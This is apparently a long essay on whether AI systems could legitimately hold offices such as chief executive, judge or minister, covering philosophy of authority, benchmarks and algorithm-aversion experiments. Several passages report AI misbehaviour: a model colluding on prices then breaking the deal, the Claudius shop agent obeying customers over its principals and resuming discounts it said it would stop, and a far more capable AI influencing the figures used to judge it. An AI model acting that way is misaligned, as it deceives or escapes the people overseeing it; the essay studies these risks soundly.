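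These warnings are largely about people who command machines. An AI office-holder would benefit in the same way, since it too could do without the consent of soldiers and officials. But human rulers with machine followers might still lose control. Duvenaud pointed out that kings once owned everything and had absolute power, yet became figureheads. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they kept some formal authority but lost real authority.

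*The benevolence of the butcher*, an anonymous 2023 forum post, argues that strikes would be pointless once nobody wanted human labour, and revolts pointless because robot soldiers wouldn't hesitate to shoot. One reader replied that citizens would still have the vote and that a state could still tax the owners of AI by force. This reply has some merit, since pensioners vote and receive public money although nobody needs them as workers. But the reader conceded that a military coup would be easier if the plotters didn't need many soldiers to cooperate, and thought that formal checks on power might have to become stronger to compensate.

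### Acceptance that catches up with performance

People may get used to AI office-holders that do well. If staff in the original example carried out an extra 2 percent of the AI's directives each year, the AI would match the human after five years. Altman would then be right about the next few years, but capability would be the deeper limit, because good performance would lead to acceptance.

Cowen (2026) takes a similar view in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind. He expects people to rebuild every institution around AI, but not within a year or two, because "human bottlenecks are slow". The United States took 40 years to make the best use of electricity, and he expects AI to take less time. The comparison only partly applies to an AI boss, because people did not have to take orders from electricity.

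People can change their minds about AI quickly when they see what it does. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 296 people to design simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent. Two thirds of them also watched an AI design a game without human input. Before seeing its idea, they predicted that other people would pay 9 cents less for the AI's game than for their own. A separate group of 180 creative professionals predicted a gap of 17 cents. Both groups switched to favouring the AI as soon as they read its idea, before playing the game. The switch was justified, because in the first study players were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones.

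But a chief executive's decisions may take years to prove right or wrong, whereas a reader can judge an idea for a game in a minute. An AI system also has trouble building a record in a post if nobody will appoint it. It can practise by making decisions for a person who formally holds the post, but that person may get the credit.

### A taste for human leaders

Some posts might stay human however well AI systems perform. The economist Anton Korinek expects people to keep some jobs "merely for the fact of being human", even where AI could do them better and more cheaply. He calls these "nostalgic jobs". Colvin (2023), in *A.I. might have what it takes to replace the C-suite*, suggests that top executives' posts may be prime candidates to become such jobs. Korinek told Colvin that it would eventually be possible to automate everything chief executives do, so his argument rests on people's preference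 for humans.

The Harvard law professor David Wilkins told Colvin that a leader has to make the right decision and persuade people to feel good about it. He thought people want to feel that another human being has heard and judged them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives an economic reason to want a human. A person can guarantee the work of AI agents by staking their reputation on it, and a well-known person can serve as a focal point that helps others coordinate. If people value these functions, their preference for humans is practical rather than nostalgic, and an AI could compete only if someone found another way to provide the guarantee.

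Experiments on whether people prefer human work have produced mixed results. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) describes auctions by Mandel and Imas in which people paid less for art when they believed AI had been involved. Even slight involvement caused a large drop.

Conlon and Schwardmann found nothing like this for games. They told only some players who had designed each game. Those players were willing to pay 6.0 cents more for the AI's games than for human-designed ones, and the other players would pay 6.8 cents more, a difference too small to mean anything. The players who weren't told couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart, so they hadn't simply guessed the designer. Telling players that the human designer would receive their money made no difference either.

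The two results may differ because people often buy art partly for the person behind it, whereas they play a one-minute game for fun. A chief executive's job involves both kinds of value. A worker who wants clear instructions and regular pay may not care who provides them, but a worker who wants praise from someone they respect may care a lot. If contamination also applies to leaders, it would harm the human front more than the AI adviser, because people would stop accepting the front as soon as they discovered how many of the decisions came from the AI.

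If staff were equally willing to follow the AI and the human, the AI in the example would be worth 81 and the human 54, so a company that kept the human simply because it preferred a human would lose 27 points. Shareholders might tolerate that loss until a competitor switched to the AI. Courts don't have competitors in the same sense, so a preference for human judges could last much longer.

### Managers with something to lose

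An AI system can also fail to get a post because the people who must approve it would lose power if it did. In a 2026 working paper, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager's AI Dilemma*, Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang use the term "self-disruptive technologies" for systems that improve an organisation's performance but weaken the role of whoever approves them. A manager may go from deciding to monitoring, lose decisions to a central team or an algorithm, or end up with influence over fewer people and a smaller budget. A procurement manager might therefore delay an AI tool that clearly saves money.

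Their argument is conceptual, and the summary includes no measurements of how often this happens. It does fit the sequence Drago and Laine describe, in which companies automate everybody except the top executives. Drago and Laine remark that this is a natural decision when the top executives are the ones making it.

Narayandas and Zhang suggest making adoption easier for managers to accept. Companies could redefine managers' roles around harder judgements, promise them a future in the organisation and give them the right to override the system. In the human front calculation, the chief executive's overrides lose the company 5.4 points. That loss might be worth accepting to secure her agreement, even if the overrides did not improve decisions.

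If managers' self-interest is the main obstacle, slow adoption doesn't show that staff won't obey an AI, because nobody would have asked them to.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations all predict that people will hold most offices for now, so counting human office-holders can't settle which is right. A study could help by following the same employees under an AI manager for several years and publishing how its decisions turned out. If acceptance only lags behind performance, employees should carry out more of the AI's directives as its record improves. If they simply prefer human leaders, the share of directives they carry out should level off, even among those who agree that the AI decides better.

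An experiment could separate these more quickly by borrowing the design of the games study. Researchers would give everybody the same directives, tell half that a person wrote them and half that an AI did, and show some people in each half the author's record. A gap in acceptance among people who had seen the record would be better evidence of a taste for humans than a gap among people who hadn't. The directives would also need to include some bad ones, because a worker who refuses only those is exercising good judgement.

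Asking people for their reasons is cheaper, but the answers are harder to interpret. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) includes a scheme for sorting people's reasons for not wanting an AI's help in dividing tasks between an employee and an AI. It distinguishes between people who think the AI would get the decisions wrong, people who think the decisions need a human, and people who just want to decide for themselves. That is close to the distinction needed here. However, the category for decisions that need a human includes the worry that an AI would neglect the employee's wellbeing, a problem that a better AI might fix.

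Vacancies can help test whether managers' self-interest is the main obstacle. A chief executive who is about to retire has less to lose from an AI successor than one who hopes to stay for ten years. If self-interest is the main obstacle, we would expect companies to hand over more of the job to AI when the post is vacant. We would expect the same in takeovers like the one Skyfall is planning, where the buyer can install its AI without the old management's approval.

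Researchers could test Altman's claim by looking at when and where AI systems replace office-holders. If capability is the limit, this should happen soon after better models appear. If acceptance by staff is the limit, it should happen first in companies with few employees. Small companies are also easier to run, though, so a fair test would compare two businesses of similar complexity, such as a heavily automated warehouse and one of the same size with several hundred workers.

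## Whether better judgement gives a right to command: the philosophical argument

A worker or citizen might have a good reason to refuse to follow a more capable AI even when its decisions are better. If Altman is right that people shouldn't trust other people more than an AI, refusing is a mistake. Weber's three grounds explain why people believe a ruler has a right to command, while philosophers ask when that belief is correct.

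### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that authorities earn obedience by helping people do what they already had reason to do. Under its central test, the *normal justification thesis*, someone has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that apply to you by following their directives than by deciding for yourself.

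Suppose an AI system tells farmers in a dry valley on which days to draw water from the river. Each farmer already has reasons to keep her crops alive and to leave enough water for the farms downstream. One farmer chooses correctly on 60 days in 100 when she decides for herself, and the system chooses correctly on 85. By Raz's test she should follow the system, because the test does not require an authority to be a person.

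If she treated its instructions as advice and followed her own judgement whenever she disagreed, she would again be right on only 60 days in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 43 days in 100, and the system will be right on 34 of those. This is why Raz thinks a legitimate directive should replace her own judgement about what to do, instead of being one more thing for her to weigh.

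The system's authority therefore varies by person and by subject. A neighbour who is a hydrologist might do better by ignoring the system, and if so it has no authority over him. Raz also adds an *independence condition*, which limits authority to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for yourself. Even a system that chose better husbands than people do would have no authority over whom the farmer marries.

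How much the independence condition limits an AI office-holder depends on the office. Hardly anyone needs to decide personally which warehouse a parcel goes through, so the condition would not affect most of a chief executive's orders. An AI education minister would be harder to justify, because people may reasonably want to decide for themselves what their children learn about their country's history, even if they decide badly.

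Raz's theory also requires that the farmer be able to form a reliable belief about whether the system is a legitimate authority. Placani criticises the theory over this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If nobody has checked the water system's record, the farmer has no more reason to obey it than to obey one whose directives are guesses.

Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* adds a related condition: an expert's authority makes up for the subject's own unreliability, so the expert lacks authority if obeying her brings back very similar problems. If three companies sell rival water systems and only a hydrologist could tell which is good, the farmer is no better at choosing a system than she was at choosing her watering days. Independent inspectors could solve this by publishing each system's results. On Raz's view, then, refusing to obey a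 capable AI can be reasonable today and become a mistake once the AI has a good public record.

Some philosophers doubt that even a proven record creates a duty to obey. Fabienne Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* reports Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz does not distinguish sharply enough between expertise and authority. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) explains that an expert gives people reasons to believe something, while a practical authority gives them reasons to act. A dentist who is right about flossing gives her patient an excellent reason to floss, but a patient who doesn't floss has not disobeyed anyone. Peter also argues that political questions are often too complex for anyone's expertise to be robust enough. A better AI might have such expertise, but this would be hard to confirm for questions whose answers nobody can check.

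### What makes the expert the boss

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) uses the term *expert/boss fallacy* for the step from knowing best to having a right to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

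Estlund proposes that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. He doesn't list every view that fails to qualify, but he excludes those of people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race should rule others. A view can be qualified and still be wrong. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, an atheist could object to a state that forced her to live by Catholic doctrine. Likewise, an AI might know best how to run a health service, but citizens who reasonably doubt this could reject its claim to rule them.

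Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. If democracy were valuable only because it is fair, a coin flip would do as well as an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not release a convicted prisoner even if the jury got it wrong, partly because trials are much better than chance at finding the truth. Democratic laws can bind people for the same reason, even if an expert might have written better ones. So an AI would not gain the right to replace a parliament just by being more accurate.

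However, another part of Estlund's theory could support an AI's claim to authority. He argues that refusing to accept someone's authority may not free you from it if the refusal is morally wrong. Suppose a friend who has helped you a great deal needs help cleaning his garage, and it would be wrong to refuse to work under his direction. Estlund thinks you then have a duty to follow his instructions, even if you never agreed to. If an AI were the only one able to organise enough food to prevent a famine, it might also be wrong to refuse its direction, and people might have a duty to follow it even if they refused.

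Estlund avoids this result for human experts by conjecturing that no undemocratic arrangement would look better than democracy from every qualified point of view. The conjecture is plausible now, but a long record of excellent decisions by an AI could make it less so. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also argues, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, that Estlund's objection does not defeat every argument for rule by the knowledgeable. Part of the objection is that such rule ranks some citizens as wiser than others. An AI ruler would not do this directly, since it isn't a citizen, but it would give considerable influence to the citizens who trained it.

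The objection is much weaker inside a company. An employee agreed to follow orders within some range when she took the job, and her contract might not require those orders to come from a person. If she knew then that she would have an AI manager and had other offers, her consent answers Estlund's question. Her consent counts for less if the company replaced her human manager with an AI later and she can't afford to leave.

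### Decisions that people can understand

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* extends Estlund's worry to machines. He uses *algocracy* to mean a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can participate in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even if the decisions are good.

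Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software stores each item wherever there is space. Staff can understand why this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that governments will end up in the same position. He thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax system uses, not just know that it picks out likely evaders, though they don't have to understand every detail.

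Danaher doubts that human review would fix the problem, because the few people able to review such a system would become a new elite whom everyone else had to trust. He also considers giving every citizen an AI helper, but most people would have to rely on somebody else to build it, and they might do best by deferring to it. In chess teams of people and computers, top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often.

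Danaher does not recommend that governments get rid of these systems. They can help understaffed agencies catch tax evaders, and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. But if such benefits can outweigh a loss of understanding, understanding is not strictly a requirement. His argument gives people a reason to be reluctant about an AI minister, but a good enough AI minister could outweigh that reason.

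*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies to Danaher that opacity matters only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties, so standards designed for human rulers may not apply to them. This argument gives too little weight to the duties of the people who install the algorithms. For example, a minister who hands benefit decisions to software still owes claimants an explanation.

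In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar places the duty to explain decisions on those who hold power. He asks what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. A wise dictator may use power for good ends, but people still have reason to overthrow him because he is a dictator. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar argues that a community is not governing itself if the people who rule it lack the authority to do so.

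Lazar argues that citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them have the right to govern and are doing it properly. He imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of who was chosen. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you cannot tell whether she is a constable, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

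He thinks governments owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the person a decision affects. Citizens need to know which rules an AI model applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike and who authorised it, but not how it works internally. Australia's "Robodebt" system used people's average income as the basis for thousands of demands to repay benefits. People could see from this that it was applying a rule it should not have applied, without studying the code.

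One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug nobody can explain over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that doctors can test drugs in trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors. But if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software predicts he would be rearrested, nobody will learn whether he would have been. By this reasoning, a company could test an AI purchasing manager much as doctors test a drug, but an AI judge would be much harder to test.

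Human officials may not know their own reasons either, and often make them up afterwards. Lazar answers that institutions can explain their procedures and evidence without knowing what any official was thinking, and that algorithmic systems could in principle do this too. His argument therefore allows AI in government under certain conditions.

### A ruler far more capable than its subjects

These conditions may be much harder to meet if the AI is far more capable than the people overseeing it. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines a superintelligent system with authority over one limited area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can overrule or dissolve the system, and must regularly decide whether to renew its mandate. Rost assumes the system at least tries to do its job, and assesses it on six dimensions: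 legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, non-domination, subsidiarity and institutional resilience.

He finds that four of them fail because of the arrangement itself, and thinks better institutions might repair two of these failures. *Subsidiarity*, or taking decisions at the lowest level that can handle them, would be hard to maintain because the system would outperform national governments at almost everything, giving them reason to hand over more and more. But an independent body could enforce limits on the system's mandate. *Institutional resilience* fails because everything depends on one system, but several systems that check one another could reduce the danger.

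The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to fix. Rost's test of legitimacy requires rulers to give reasons that citizens can assess. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might reveal reasoning that is currently hidden, but they would not help if people could see every step and still not understand it, as Rost expects with a superintelligent system.

*Non-domination* comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. Citizens can usually reduce this power by replacing officials or changing their mandate. With AI rulers, the power comes from the gap in ability between them and humans, which would remain after these reforms. Rost concludes that both problems need new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and subjects have roughly similar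 minds.

The system also fails on *accountability* and *corrigibility* (whether people can correct it or shut it down). Rost thinks technical progress might resolve those failures, although he is less confident about corrigibility.

Rost's claim about incomprehensible reasons is open to question, because an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. A superintelligent system might propose a treaty that no diplomat would have thought of, but that they could all see was advantageous. Its forecasts might be harder to check if they depended on millions of small correlations. Rost accepts that if better tools could make the system's reasoning understandable, explaining the failure of legitimacy would no longer require new theory.

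He also considers the objection that a machine ruler is bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. This shows not everything fails the tests, but someone who judges governments only by the outcomes they produce could still think the tests are unfair to the machine.

### Central banks and ballots

Most people could not explain how a central bank sets interest rates, or follow a long court judgment, yet they are subject to both. Rost replies that somebody else can check these institutions. Legislators and their economists can compare inflation with the bank's target, question its governor and eventually appoint another. A determined reader could work through a 200-page judgment. These checks work separately, so even if a bank is secretive, legislators can replace its head. With a superintelligent system, the checks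 might all fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work.

The comparison with central banks therefore supports giving authority to an AI whose judgement is only moderately better than its overseers'. If such a system set interest rates under a published inflation target, legislators could judge it much as they judge a governor. A far more capable system might learn to influence the figures they use to judge it, and then even Raz's test would be hard to apply.

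A country could also vote to make an AI its finance minister. Lazar holds that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, so the vote would largely answer Estlund's question. But he compares authorisation to consent, and consent is doubtful when it is uninformed, and people must be able to withdraw it. Voters who had seen the system's record and could remove the system the following year would be in a much better position to authorise it than voters who had only its developer's word.

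Rost worries that after such a vote, legislatures that see an AI do well in one area may sensibly hand it another, and then another, until they have given away most of their power through democratic decisions. Voters might still have the right to take that power back, but if the finance ministry had stopped employing people who could write a budget, there would be nobody to replace the system.

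## Tests of AI systems on the work of executives, judges and managers

By Raz's test, an AI system can have authority only over people who would do better by following it than by deciding for themselves. Researchers have begun to collect evidence on this by testing AI models on simulated versions of the work of executives, judges and managers. The results were mixed as of late 2026, and each means little without the date of the model tested.

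### Chief executives and finance chiefs

The best-known test of an AI chief executive is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Between February and July of that year, 344 people, some of them students and others senior executives at a South Asian bank, ran a car company in a computer game. heise online's *AI as boss* describes the game as a coarse digital copy of the US car industry. Entrepreneur reports that players had to raise the company's market value and avoid being fired by a virtual board for as long as possible.

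GPT-4o beat the human players on profit and market share, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, whose researchers published the results in Harvard Business Review that September. But it struggled to handle sudden shocks and to keep the job. Mudassir, one of the researchers, attributed this to changes that "require a new way of thinking".

Later models have not always done better. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on a business school game about a battery company. Over eight periods, the player divides a research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80 percent of revenue at the start, and a new one. The researchers hid the game's identifying details so that models could not rely on having read about it. They combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology into one score.

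Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the average score of 249 MBA students. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all released later in 2025, scored below that average. The newer models tended to make high profits from the old technology and invest too little in the new one. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on how the score weighs the three results. An owner who cared only about profit over the eight periods might have preferred GPT-5 to the students.

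Students are also a weak stand-in for executives. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven AI models with two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14. Each participant ran the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. Each month they could close the books to get an accurate picture of the company's position, try to raise money, or wait. A company that ran out of cash scored zero.

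Both professionals survived, with an average score of $152 million. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, averaged $79 million. Only 16 percent of the AI runs lasted the full 132 months. GPT-5.4 chose to wait in 99 percent of its months and ran out of money every time. However, the two experts who checked the simulation's accounts had the same lengths of experience as the two professionals who played, so they may have been the same people. If so, they knew the game much better than the models did.

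Stronger models have done well in other simulations, though not reliably. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put each of 16 models in charge of a subscription software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The models set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers. They had to work out what customers thought from cancellations and complaints. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished the best of its three runs with $12.6 million, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished its best with $11.3 million. Only one other model finished any run with more than the starting $1 million.

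GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. It averaged $3.8 million if those runs count as zero, but a company that appointed an AI chief executive would get only one run.

A simple program that kept prices fixed and followed a few rules about advertising and capacity finished with $15.8 million, more than any of the models. But Chen and colleagues had tried many versions of the program and reported the best one, so it was in effect tuned to the simulation, an advantage the models did not have.

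*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has eight AI-run companies compete in one market, again for 500 days. Each company's score is its final cash and stock minus its starting value. GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol gained $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max gained $8,000. The other five models all lost more than a rule-based program, which lost $47,000.

Yan and colleagues also measured how a company's rivals fared when an AI ran the company instead of the program. On average, the seven rivals combined were $350,000 better off with Astra and $221,000 worse off with Sol. Shareholders would be happy with either model, but a regulator might care a lot about which one a company appointed.

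Neither of these last two studies included human players, so a model's result against a well-tuned program doesn't show whether it would run a company better than most people or a good executive would.

### Judges

An AI that runs a simulated company can be scored by the company's bank balance, but there is no agreed way to score a court case, so it is harder to tell whether an AI judge has done well.

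Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the same simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal has four versions, in which the defendant is either sympathetic or not, and the lower court's decision either follows precedent (earlier rulings on the same point) or departs from it. Comparing decisions across the versions shows which of these two factors affects the outcome.

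Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. A Washington Post columnist concluded that "legally irrelevant" factors sway real judges more easily, and that this could show either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom (quoted in University of Chicago Law School, *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*).

If a judge's job is only to apply the rules, GPT-4o did it better. It decided without favour, as Weber's ideal official would. But legal systems also give judges some discretion so that they can notice when a rule leads to a cruel result, and a judge who ignores the defendant entirely may miss this. The experiment can't settle which kind of judge is better, because people disagree about what courts are for.

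Posner and Saran argue in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support human judgement, not replace it. This is a summary of the paper, and they credit its text to Claude. Posner also argued in a public lecture that AI is unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

The experiment covers one appeal and a model from 2024. Appeals suit language models because the judge works mainly from documents. A trial judge also has to keep order and may have to decide which witness is lying. Even for appeals, a single test doesn't measure the effect of many courts using the same model. Any quirk in its rulings would affect all of those courts, rather than the cases in one judge's courtroom.

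### Managers

Several of the main tests of AI managers involve vending machines, because each task is easy but doing it well for months is hard. Andon Labs created *Vending-Bench* (2025) to measure this, and found that models' performance often got worse over long runs. The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI.

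Andon Labs has also made models compete. Claude Opus 5 won the summer 2026 competition, finishing with an average of $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because a language model plays the supplier and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe, so a high score could reflect skill at fooling another model.

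In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while Andon Labs staff filled the fridge. When a customer offered it $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25 percent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After an employee pointed this out, it said it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

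Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in a second phase, newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, largely stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin. They also had better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. It set sales targets, and discounts fell by about 80 percent. But it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two models sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its chief executive. Both used the same underlying model, so Seymour Cash tended to miss the same things as Claudius.

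Human customers exposed weaknesses that a simulation might have missed. During a vote on what to call the AI chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for one name. Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff called Mihir was the real chief executive, and the project's organisers had to give the post back to Seymour Cash. Futurism reported that a similar pair of agents at a newspaper's office started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. These systems could not reliably tell whose instructions to follow, which an office-holder must be able to do.

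Newer models have run larger simulated businesses. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse to run for 180 simulated days. They modelled the customers on sales records from 99 real machines. New stock took about three days to arrive, and each visit to refill a machine cost 35 yuan.

Each model started with 40,000 yuan, and all 15 runs made a profit. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000 yuan on average, while the other four models finished with between 92,000 and 148,000. A program that used standard inventory formulas and had no information the models lacked finished with 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and grew the business only 2.9 times as much, but it was still good value, bringing in more than 1,100 yuan for each dollar spent on running it.

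The models showed little sign of learning on the job. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, though changing conditions may explain some of this. GLM-5.3-Flash ordered four impossible deliveries on day 163, corrected the problem, and ordered the same four again on day 168.

### Longer tasks

More general tests suggest that models were improving quickly at long tasks. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put this at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks.

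This doesn't mean the model could do two days of a chief executive's work, because METR's tasks come mostly from software and have a clear test of success. Few executive decisions have one. A success rate of one half would also be too low for someone who approves mergers.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. If the claim is right, the system does a lot of skilled work but, like an intern, carries out directives without issuing any.

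### What the simulations leave out

In most of these simulations, a directive takes effect as soon as the model gives it. In one AutoVend run, DeepSeek's model sent a simulated worker to refill a machine, then sent them back the next day with four more items, for another 35 yuan. A real worker might have asked whether the trip could wait, so obedient simulated staff can make an AI manager look worse as well as better.

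*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) comes closer to a real organisation. Its AI chief executive has to divide resources among four executives, each with different priorities and private information. The test can show how well the chief executive weighs their claims, but because the executives are also AI models, it can't show whether a human finance director would cooperate after losing the argument. Han and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own simulation, which has no board or department heads and may not capture human irrationality.

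The simulated world also has very little law. AutoVend fines a company 1,000 yuan for each expired product it sells, but a model can treat the fine as another business cost. When vending machine operators fixed prices, there was no competition authority to punish them, and no employees resigned in disgust or customers sued. The simulations also run quickly, so researchers can compare complete careers that would take real executives a year or more.

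In the earlier arithmetic, these scores are estimates of the quality of a system's decisions, on the assumption that people carry out all of them. High scores are therefore evidence for the capability part of Altman's claim, but they do not test the part about acceptance.

### Persuasion as a capability

Getting people to follow directives is itself a skill. If AI systems became good enough at it, people would accept more directives from better models, and Altman's two limits would no longer be fully separate.

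There is some evidence that AI systems are developing the persuasive skill that managers need. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. An AI manager with this skill might persuade reluctant staff to follow its orders.

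But managing someone is not much like asking for a single donation. An employee hears from her AI manager every day and has time to notice when its arguments turn out to be wrong. And if the system has to persuade the shelf-stacker each time a pallet of yoghurt has to be thrown away, it doesn't have authority over her in Barnard's sense, because she is still deciding each case for herself. The company also loses the time that authority is supposed to save.

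Persuasion would help more if the system used it once, to convince staff to generally follow its directives, which could widen their zone of indifference. But this would give them no better reason to trust its decisions unless its arguments rested on a record they could check. A system that was more persuasive than competent could win acceptance it didn't deserve.

An executive also has to resist persuasion. Customers asked Claudius and Seymour Cash for discounts, refunds and, in one case, the chief executive's job, and they often got what they asked for. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

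## Experiments on following a machine's advice and orders

An AI system that does well in a simulated company would still need real people to act on its decisions. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades, usually by offering people a forecast from a statistical formula and seeing whether they use it. A forecast is advice that people can ignore, not a directive, but the results suggest how much influence an AI adviser would have and how often a human front would depart from its recommendations. In fewer experiments, machines make requests of people, hand out rewards or give opinions on moral questions.

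### Seeing the machine make mistakes

Algorithms usually predict better than people do. In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that algorithms were about 10 percent more accurate on average. People often choose the human forecaster anyway. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and found that it gets stronger when people see the algorithm make predictions.

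In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played a business school's admissions officer. They read facts from a real student's application, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful the student had been compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases that showed them the model's accuracy, their own, or both, while others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

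Seeing how the model performed made people less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's predictions and a person's, and 83 percent of them saw the model do better. As a group, those 741 people were still among the least likely to choose the model. In two of the studies, 1,446 people recruited online estimated where US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it.

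People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's. Seeing the model perform lowered participants' confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person perform lowered their confidence in that person in only one. Participants who were equally confident in both usually chose the human. By Raz's test they should have followed the model, which would have earned them more on average.

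If staff react in the same way, a longer record may not make them more willing to accept an AI manager, because the record will include its mistakes. But the models in these studies made mistakes constantly. In the admissions task, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average, so anyone who watched 15 predictions would almost certainly see several bad ones. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would choose an algorithm if it outperformed humans by enough, for example if they saw it get everything right. Staff might respond differently to an AI manager that made one visible mistake a month.

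In another of the studies, 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, rather than their own. They bet on the model more often than people in the first study had, although seeing it perform still made them less likely to choose it. Staff comparing a human boss with an AI are also choosing between two judgements that aren't their own. The boss, like the participants in the first study, is comparing the AI's judgement with their own, and may be more reluctant than staff to accept it. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but the result fits Narayandas and Zhang's argument that managers resist systems that would weaken their own role.

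### Letting people adjust the answer

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey followed up with *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), which found that giving people some control over a model's predictions reduced the aversion. They asked 288 people to predict how well high-school students had scored on a maths test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people could not change the model's predictions, 32 percent chose to use it. When they could change each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent did. Another group could overrule the model completely in 10 of the 20 cases, and 73 percent of them used it.

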